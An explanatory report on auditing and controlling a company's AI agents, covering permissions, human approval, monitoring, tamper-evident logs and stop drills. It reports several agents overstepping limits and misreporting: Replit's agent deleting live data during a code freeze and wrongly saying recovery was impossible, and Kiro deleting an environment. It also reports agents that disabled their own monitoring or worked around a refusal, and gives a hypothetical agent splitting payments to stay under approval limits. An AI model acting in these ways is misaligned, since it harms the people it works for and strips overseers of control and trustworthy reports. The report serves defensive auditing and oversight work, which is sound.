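In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr. He had imposed a code freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), he posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent also told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's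 chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

The agent clearly failed, because Lemkin had plainly told it to freeze the code and it deleted live data instead. It wrote afterwards that it had "panicked", but this is only more text from the same model and explains very little. The permissions failed too. Lemkin had imposed the freeze only by asking for it, and since the deletion went through, the agent must still have been able to delete live data during the freeze.

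Masad's response focused on the agent's permissions. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically". An agent working on a development copy then can't touch customers' data, even if it disobeys every instruction, unless it has another route to the live system. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. If that mode really removes the agent's ability to make changes, a user who makes a request like Lemkin's no longer has to rely on the agent to obey it.

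Lemkin was also lucky that the agent was wrong when it told him it had destroyed every version of the database. An access review should establish whether an agent can delete a database and all its backups, because the company couldn't recover the data if it did.

### AWS and Kiro: two accounts of one outage

The Financial Times reported that before an AWS outage in December 2025, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Standard's summary of the report, a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, with no mandatory review by a second person. The Financial Times's sources also described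 an earlier outage that involved another Amazon tool, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon disputes much of the press account of the December outage.

Amazon attributes the December event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event interrupted one service, which helps customers track their AWS costs, in one of its 39 regions. It also says no customers inquired about the interruption, and calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer involved was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

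There are reasons to doubt both accounts. The newspaper relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon, which makes Kiro, has an interest in blaming a setting. The dispute over AI's part in Amazon's outages continued in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

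Both accounts of the December outage give the agent broader permissions than it should have had, so the differences between the accounts matter little for an access review. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, though it is less clear that an engineer would have. If the Financial Times is correct, Kiro exercised poor judgement and was able to act on it because its permissions were excessive. A better model might make such a choice less often, but a narrower role would have prevented the deletion whoever attempted it.

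If Kiro asks for permission by default, and the engineers let it work without intervention, as the senior employee said, then somebody had presumably relaxed the default or approved the changes without much thought. A reviewer should check the settings that were in force at the time and not rely on the product's defaults.

AWS has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applied to agents' access. An auditor would need to know both before judging the control's design.

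### Do tight permissions make agents useless?

Restricting an agent makes it less useful. Much of its value comes from working out for itself how to reach a goal, and if it has to stop whenever it needs a file that nobody foresaw, a clerk might finish sooner. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at launch. Slow approval can also weaken oversight. The AWS advice on limits draws on interviews with 154 executives, and Markovic reports that when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, which leaves the company with agents that its access reviews are unlikely to find.

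Government security agencies nevertheless favour caution. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on AI agents with another US agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as recommending that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk tasks. Read literally, that rules out an agent that pays 20,000 invoices a month, but the reasoning behind it is easier to apply. In a passage quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices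 mature.

A company can keep much of the benefit by expanding the agent's access in stages. In its first month, the invoice agent could read everything it needs and draft payments for a clerk to release. If its matches prove accurate, the company could let it schedule payments of up to $500 to suppliers on file, later raise the limit to $5,000, and lower it again if errors increase. The AWS report recommends this approach: "Treat it like probation for a new hire". However, probation mostly tests ordinary work, so a few months without problems are a poor reason to let the agent edit bank details.

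Access can also be temporary. With just-in-time access, which Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend, the agent receives a right when a task requires it and loses it when the task ends. If the payment run lasts one hour each evening, the agent can make payments only during that hour, and a thief who steals its credentials at noon can't use them to pay anyone. Temporary access protects much less against prompt injection, because an agent that has read a forged email may act on it while it holds the right.

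A narrower method is to authorise a single transaction, such as a payment of up to $812 for one invoice into the account on file. NIST points to an existing specification, Rich Authorization Requests, that supports authorisations this detailed. A program with no language model in it could issue the authorisation whenever the invoice, the order and the delivery record match. The agent would still read invoices in hundreds of formats, but persuading it to make a payment would no longer be enough to move money.

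Invoice processing suits these methods because the company knows the steps in advance. Coding and research are harder, since the agent may have good reason to use a tool that nobody anticipated. It then makes more sense to give the agent wide freedom inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with copies of what it needs, and to control what passes from the sandbox to the live systems. This restricts the agent's work very little, but someone has to build the copies and keep them up to date.

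### NIST's work on agent identity

An auditor might hope to measure the invoice agent against an official standard for agent identity. NIST is working on guidance but hasn't finished it. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published the concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November that still calls the demonstration project "planned". The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and a hub for resources, and in mid-November it still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

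Related work has moved faster. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the temporary digital passes that let a program into a system. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is a sequel to the August post on old bad habits. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had asked the public about agent security more generally. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

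The NCCoE intends to produce a practice guide with worked examples. The guide may not fully cover the invoice agent, because Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which could include a supplier's agent. In the meantime, management can base its own criteria on what NIST's staff already recommend. It could require every agent to have its own identity, credentials that expire, and rights that match a written description of its task. An auditor could establish in an afternoon that the supervisor's old account would fail the first and last requirements.

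## Human approval: when a sign-off works as a control

Even with narrow permissions, the invoice agent will need to do some things that the company won't let it do alone, such as paying an $80,000 invoice. The usual solution is to have a person approve these actions. How much protection this gives depends on what the person does before clicking "approve".

A person can check an agent's work before, during or after an action. With approval, the agent waits until somebody allows the action. With supervision, it keeps working while somebody watches and can interrupt. With review, somebody examines the actions later, usually only a sample. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to move from approval towards supervision. They use automatic approval more often than new users (over 40% against 20%), but they also interrupt the agent more often (about 9% against 5%).

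The right choice depends largely on whether the company can undo the action. If the agent books an invoice to the wrong department, an accountant who notices next month can move it. If it pays a thief, the money has probably gone by the time anyone checks. Checking a 10% sample gives a reasonable estimate of how often bad payments occur, but the sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including any particular one. Supervision suits slow work better than a payment run that finishes in two minutes.

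### What the reviewer needs

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives four conditions for effective oversight. The system must let people intervene, and those people must have the relevant information, the power to override the system and intentions that fit the job. For a sign-off, an auditor would want to see that the reviewer has enough information, time, competence and authority to refuse, and sometimes does.

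Approvers often lack the information they need. A clerk who sees "Pay $9,400 to Harlow Packaging?" can't tell whether the goods arrived or whether somebody recently changed Harlow's bank details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 31 of them partly to approval requests that showed users a command but not what it would do to their files. The clerk should see the order, the delivery record and the recent history of the supplier's account, taken directly from the company's systems. A summary by the agent isn't enough, because the agent may have based it on a forged email.

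A reviewer's authority can exist only on paper. In Australia's Robodebt system, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued. A head of accounts payable could produce the same result by praising whoever clears the approval queue first. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from the approval, as a manager would if their project were waiting for the supplier's goods.

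People who approve an agent's work can lose the skill needed to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this applies to people who oversee agents, and recommends that they regularly do the underlying task unaided. A clerk who still matches some invoices by hand each week is more likely to recognise an odd one.

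### How people answer agents' requests

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from software development, where agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since most commands are probably harmless, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, though people also reject plans simply because they prefer another approach.

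An experiment in the August report is more informative because the researchers knew which request should be refused. They had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check of each command by a language model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

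Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. A clerk who handles real money may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply to clerks too, since approving invoices is at least as repetitive as approving commands.

Adding a human sign-off to an automated check improves protection only if the person catches commands that the check misses. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone. A sign-off by a tired person can therefore add almost no protection while making a company's controls look stronger.

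Automated checks also miss some unauthorised actions. Anthropic tested an earlier version of one such check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it let 17% through. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, partly explains people's poor results. An audit cited by EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't prove the officers trusted the system blindly, because it may usually have been right. An auditor would need to know how often they agreed with it when it was wrong.

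Fatigue and deadlines can also lead people to approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be wary of software that learns from past approvals when to stop asking. In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

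### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Agents can also produce more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

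By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

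Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had caught little, or the automated reviewers were an adequate replacement. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the reversal rate misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The finding is a fair argument against requiring a person to review everything. It is less reassuring about payments, because developers often notice when a bad code change breaks something, whereas a payment to a thief may look normal until the real supplier complains.

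Company-wide averages can also be misleading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI developers' open-source projects, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for much of the gap. An auditor should break approvals down by agent and by reviewer before drawing conclusions.

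### Should the clerk check everything?

Suppose the invented company starts cautiously and has its agent send a clerk 400 approval requests a day. At 30 seconds each, the requests take the clerk 3 hours and 20 minutes. If four of each day's requests are wrong and the clerk catches half of them, two get through each day, or 500 over a year of 250 working days.

The clerk could instead spend the same time on only the 40 riskiest requests, at five minutes each. If those 40 include three of the four wrong requests and the clerk catches 90% of them, 1.3 wrong requests a day get through: 0.3 that the clerk misses and the one outside the 40. The result depends heavily on how well the company picks the 40. If the 40 include only two of the four wrong requests, more errors get through than when the clerk reviews every request.

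| What the clerk checks | Wrong requests the clerk sees | Caught per day | Get through per day | Get through per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, 30 seconds each | 4 | 2 | 2 | 500 |
| The 40 riskiest, well chosen, 5 minutes each | 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 325 |
| The 40 riskiest, poorly chosen, 5 minutes each | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 550 |

Fixed rules should select the 40 requests, not the agent's own confidence. The rules could pick out large payments, new suppliers, recently changed bank details and amounts that don't match the order. They would also tend to catch the requests where a mistake costs most, a factor the table doesn't include. The other 360 would still go through automatic checks, such as for duplicates, and a clerk could review a random sample to see what the rules miss.

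The clerk may also pay closer attention when reviewing only the well-chosen 40 requests. Of these, 7.5% are wrong, compared with 1% of all 400, and EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

But the 90% catch rate is an assumption, and fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The agent asked one group to approve every action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20.1 percentage points. They had chosen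 "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in that group.

The two designs differed in several ways, so Yan's experiment can't show exactly why the rules did worse. But the company should give the clerk a specific task for the five minutes, not just hope that they concentrate. For example, the clerk could work out the correct amount from the order and delivery record before seeing the agent's figure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of prior commitment because people tend to be swayed by an answer they have already seen.

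A second reviewer is another option. If two clerks each miss half the errors independently, only a quarter of the errors get past both, so one wrong request a day would get through instead of two. The second review doubles the hours, and its benefit shrinks if the second clerk can see that the first has already approved.

### How an auditor tests approval

An auditor can start with the reviewer's refusal rate, but it is only useful when compared with the share of requests that are wrong. If 1% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and so might one who barely reads them. The auditor therefore samples approved requests, decides each one again from the original records and counts how many the reviewer should have refused. A high refusal rate can also indicate a problem. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment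 tool for EU institutions, advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

Auditors can easily get the time per decision from the logs. If a clerk approved 400 requests between 4:00 and 4:20 one afternoon, each took an average of three seconds, which isn't long enough to open the invoice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't increase when the requests become more complicated. Long review times are weaker evidence that the clerk read the request, because it may have sat open while the clerk was away.

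Planted errors give the most direct evidence. In bag screening, software already does this by occasionally adding a fictional threat to an X-ray image and recording whether the screener spots it. The company could add forged invoices to the queue, as long as the payment system blocks them even if the clerk approves them. Some should appear late in the shift, given how far refusals fell during Anthropic's sessions. Ten planted errors aren't enough to show that a reviewer is excellent, since someone who catches 80% of errors has an 11% chance of catching all ten (0.8 to the tenth power).

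These measurements can change the behaviour they are meant to record. A clerk with a target for refusals can meet it by rejecting harmless invoices. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the measurements amount to workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse them to judge performance. It seems fairer, and probably more useful, to treat missed errors first as a sign that the queue is too long or the screen is unclear.

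The auditor should also test what happens when nobody answers an approval request, by leaving one open past its deadline in a copy of the company's systems. The agent might wait, pass the request to a deputy, cancel the payment or go ahead. If it goes ahead, the company has no approval control whenever the clerk who approves payments is absent. Claude Code's automatic mode normally asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and stops the process if no user can respond. Cancelling is the safer default for payments too, but the company needs a deputy to approve requests, or suppliers will go unpaid and somebody will be tempted to switch off the approval step.

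Auditors need to test refusals separately. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the clerk refuses a $9,000 payment, for example, the invoice agent might split it into two payments of $4,500, each below a $5,000 approval limit. The auditor can refuse a request in the copy and watch what the agent tries next. For live payments, the auditor compares the amount and bank account the clerk approved with those the bank received, since an agent may do something different from what it asked to do.

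### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

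Article 14 covers much of what a reviewer needs, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't specify how much time a reviewer must have. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. At the invented company, that context would include the length of the queue and the clerk's targets, neither of which the agent's provider controls. A company could buy a system that meets Article 14 and still have a clerk who approves everything in three seconds.

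Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. An online edition of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The invoice agent probably falls outside Article 14 even after those dates. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses, and paying suppliers doesn't obviously belong to any of them. The company would need to reassess whether Article 14 applies if it gave the agent other work, such as ranking job applicants.

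## Monitoring and records: whether a failure would be noticed, stopped and explained

If the clerk reviews only the 40 riskiest requests each day, nobody looks at most of the invoice agent's payments before they go out. Automatic checks will stop some bad payments. The cost of the rest depends on how soon somebody notices them and how quickly that person can stop the agent. The company must also be able to work out what went wrong, or it may switch the agent back on with the same fault.

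### Logs, monitoring, alerts and audit trails

Logging means recording events as they happen, such as when a payment system writes a line for every payment. Monitoring means examining those events for signs of trouble, while the agent is working or soon after. Alerting means getting a finding to somebody who has to act on it. An audit trail is a record from which a person can later reconstruct an action and the authority for it. A project team's claim that it logs everything may well be true, but the board still doesn't know whether anybody reads the logs.

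Each alert needs a named recipient, a deputy and a deadline. On 1 August 2012, before the stock market opened, a system at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error in the firm's order router. Nobody acted on them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. According to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and lacked adequate written procedures for responding to a serious incident. The router was ordinary software, but the invoice agent's warnings could just as easily go to a shared mailbox that nobody is responsible for checking.

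### What a usable record holds

*Audit and Accountability*, from FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services, requires records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. An agent's record needs more detail, because the cause of a payment may be an email the agent read an hour earlier. For one payment, the record might contain the following.

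| What the record must establish | Example |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The invoice agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| On whose authority | The head of accounts payable, under the payment policy of 1 March |
| What it read | The supplier's email and invoice, the purchase order, the delivery record |
| Which tool it called, with which inputs | Payment system: $4,800 to the account ending 0032 |
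| What resulted | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference number |
| Who approved | No approval required below $5,000 |

The last entry should state that the payment needed no approval, because a blank could also mean that somebody forgot to record the approval. The company should also keep its own copy of whatever the agent read, because the access review showed that the agent's account could delete all the department's mail, including the email that explains a payment.

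FedRAMP also requires organisations to explain why the events they log are enough to support a later investigation. An auditor can ask the project team for the same explanation. If the team can't explain how it would investigate a diverted payment, it probably chose what to log to help it fix software faults.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A log is weak evidence if somebody can change it without leaving a trace. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry carries the fingerprint of the entry before it:

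fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones below.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice for $4,800 | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Agent schedules payment of $4,800 | a3f1 | 7c2e |
| 3 | Bank accepts payment | 7c2e | 51b9 |

Suppose somebody later changes the amount in entry 2 to $480. An auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets, say, d904, but entry 3 still contains the original, 7c2e. The forger could update entry 3 to match, but that would change entry 3's fingerprint, so they would have to update every later entry too.

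The chain alone won't expose a forger who can rewrite the entire log, because a program can quickly recalculate the whole chain. It also won't reveal that somebody has deleted the most recent entries. The company can deal with both problems by sending the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that the log's administrators can't alter, such as one that internal audit runs. It can also have a separate system digitally sign the entries with a key that the administrators don't hold.

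Even an intact chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since they were written. A false entry gets a fingerprint like any other, and a payment that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. The auditor therefore compares the log with a record that the agent has no part in writing. If the bank statement lists 20,000 payments and the log has 19,940, the company has to explain why 60 are missing from the log.

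### Five properties of an auditable agent

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at four American universities, argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence. The paper names five properties the evidence must have and proposes ways to measure each. The failures in the last column apply these properties to the invoice agent.

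| Property | What the auditor can establish | Main measure | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions recorded, and of the necessary details kept for each | The log has the payment but not the bank account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of the stages of the work that appear, including retries and approvals | The log omits an earlier refusal by the clerk |
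| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | Share of rules an auditor can decide from the record | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | The log names a helper agent but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed | An administrator can edit old entries |

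Under this scheme, an auditor can find that the agent complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't show which. One missing field can leave the auditor unable to judge any payment, however many events the log contains. A system also has to reach a minimum on each property, so a signed log that omits approvals still fails. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to set those minimums and give no guidance on how.

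The team relied on three separate studies, all using tools its members had built, and has not yet measured all five properties on one working agent. One study scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The team treats these weaknesses as a sign that the projects would also be hard to audit. That seems likely, but the scan did not count missing records.

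Another study tested Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also wrote a signed, hash-chained record of every call, though the record often lacked the full chain of delegation. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model usually takes at least a second to respond. A test with 48 prepared attacks is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle a determined attacker, but the short delay is good evidence that keeping thorough records needn't slow an agent down much.

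A company needs records as well as controls that block bad actions, because it can block only what it already knows how to recognise and needs records to discover the rest. Some people would rather spend the effort on blocking, and preventing a payment to a thief is worth more than a perfect record of it. But Nian and colleagues reply that the company still needs to explain blocked actions, trace allowed ones and know who made any human override. They add that a checkpoint like Aegis can block and record at once, which is a good answer wherever a company can put one in front of every action.

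### Why the agent must not control its monitor

Companies don't usually let the person who handles the cash keep the only record of it, and NIST applies the same idea to computer logs. One of its security controls (reproduced in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*) is to keep audit records on a different system from the one being audited, so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't also get the other. NIST also warns, in a text quoted in Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9*, that people with privileged access to a system may stop the logging or change the records if that system also audits them.

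Agents can have that kind of access too. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company shouldn't rely on the agent's good intentions to protect the log, for the same reason it doesn't rely on them to limit payments.

Neither the invoice agent's account nor its developers should have permission to change or delete log entries or alter alert settings. Ideally the mailbox and the payment system write the entries themselves, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent reports. An auditor can test the agent's permissions in a copy of the systems by signing in with its credentials and trying to delete an entry and raise an alert threshold.

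Staff may not notice that a monitor has stopped working, because a working monitor also sends no alerts when nothing is wrong. The company can have the monitor send a signal every few minutes to another system, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. If the monitor is itself a language model, a forged email that fools the agent may fool the monitor too, so at least some of the monitoring should use fixed rules.

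A company can also use monitoring that the model's developer runs, which should be harder for the agent to alter. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can halt its work. The review runs in parallel with the agent, so a payment may go out before the service flags it and halts the agent. With some connections between the customer's software and the model, the service sends alerts but doesn't stop the agent, and it doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces at all. An auditor should therefore find out which connection the company uses. OpenAI also warns that the alerts aren't a complete audit history, so the company still has to keep its own.

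### Testing whether anyone would notice

An auditor can test monitoring by planting harmless events that should trigger an alert. For example, the company could set up a fictitious supplier whose bank account it owns, change the supplier's bank details and have the agent's account pay the supplier $1 a few minutes later. The staff who handle alerts shouldn't know about the test in advance, but someone senior should, so that they can keep the response from escalating too far.

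For each planted event, the auditor records when it happened, when the monitor flagged it, when a person read the alert and when that person acted on it. A monitor that flags a payment within ten seconds is of little use if nobody reads the alert until Monday, so some planted events should fall at night or at weekends.

The auditor should report the slowest response as well as the average. Suppose staff respond to 19 planted events in five minutes each, but take 60 hours to respond to one planted on a Friday evening. The median is five minutes and the mean is about three hours. A board that saw only those two figures would not know that the agent could run unchecked for a whole weekend.

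Detection results mean little without the number of false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every payment would catch every fraud. Suppose ten of the month's 20,000 payments are bad, and the monitor catches eight of them but, like Aegis, wrongly flags 1.2% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive 248 alerts, 240 of them false. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 41 hours a month, and after a few dozen false alarms in a row, staff may well start closing alerts unread. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the workload, but the monitor might then catch only six of the ten bad payments.

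The auditor can also take some alerts from the previous quarter and find out what the recipient did about each. If somebody closed 60 alerts in the same minute, the company was probably not investigating them.

### The stop drill

In a stop drill, staff stop the agent as they would in an emergency while somebody times them. Few organisations seem to do this. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of those polled, 32% said within 60 minutes, 7% said longer and 56% didn't know. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tests regularly. The full results, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, show that 39% didn't know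 whether a documented process existed.

Some of those who didn't know may work for organisations that have a good process for which someone else is responsible. But whoever notices a failure first has to know whom to call. The 32% who gave a time under an hour were also estimating, and a drill might show that their estimates were wrong.

A drill for the invoice agent could begin with a junior employee who notices a strange payment on a Saturday evening. The employee has to find someone with the authority to stop the agent, and that person has to be able to do it without first persuading the project's sponsor. The drill should measure the time until the last payment has gone out, which may be well after someone presses the button, because payments may already be queued and helper agents or scheduled jobs may keep running. OpenAI likewise says of its own service that a status reporting a successful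 block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped.

Suppliers still need to be paid while the agent is off, so the drill should include paying the most urgent invoices by hand. If nobody remembers how to do that, managers will hesitate to stop the agent in a real emergency. The company also needs to decide in advance who may switch it on again. When its monitoring stops work, OpenAI advises customers not to retry automatically, to preserve the relevant records and to have a person review any changes the agent has already made.

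### How much could the company lose before it stops the agent?

The planted events and the drill give the company an estimate of how long a failure could continue. With that figure, it can calculate the most it could lose:

maximum loss = payment limit × payments per hour × hours to stop, or the total cap if that is lower

If the payment system accepts at most 50 payments an hour from the agent, each of up to $5,000, and the company needs two hours to notice a problem and stop it, the maximum loss is $500,000. A daily cap of $50,000 would reduce that to a tenth.

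| Time to notice and stop | Without a cap | With a daily cap of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 hours | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 60 hours, from Friday 8 p.m. to Monday 8 a.m. | $15,000,000 | $200,000 |

The weekend figure is four times the cap because the cap resets at midnight and the failure spans four calendar days. Without a cap, responding twice as fast halves the company's maximum loss. With the cap, the agent can reach the limit in 12 minutes, so responding in one hour instead of two does not reduce the maximum loss unless the failure runs past midnight. Setting a cap may be cheaper than paying people to watch the agent all night.

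A daily cap of $50,000 on all payments wouldn't be practical. The company pays 20,000 invoices a month, or about 667 a day, which would leave an average of $75 for each. It could instead apply the low cap only to payments into bank accounts added or changed in the past 30 days, because diverted payments are most likely to go there. Payments to other accounts would need a much higher cap.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that every payment during the failure is wrong and as large as the system allows, and that the company recovers nothing. It covers only payments, so losses from a leak of suppliers' prices would be additional. Slow frauds are harder to contain because the hours to stop include the time before anyone notices. If a thief diverts payments for 30 days before a supplier complains, even the daily cap allows losses of up to $1.5 million. A monthly cap would limit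 those losses more tightly.

This holds only if the payment system enforces the limits. Knight Capital had financial risk controls, but it hadn't linked the account that received the trades to its automated controls on overall exposure. The SEC also found that Knight's reviews had largely listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An auditor of the invoice agent should try to exceed the cap in a copy of the systems and ask which payments don't count towards it.

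### Reconstructing one payment from the log

In the ISACA poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or no confidence. An auditor can test this confidence by asking someone to explain one payment using only the log.

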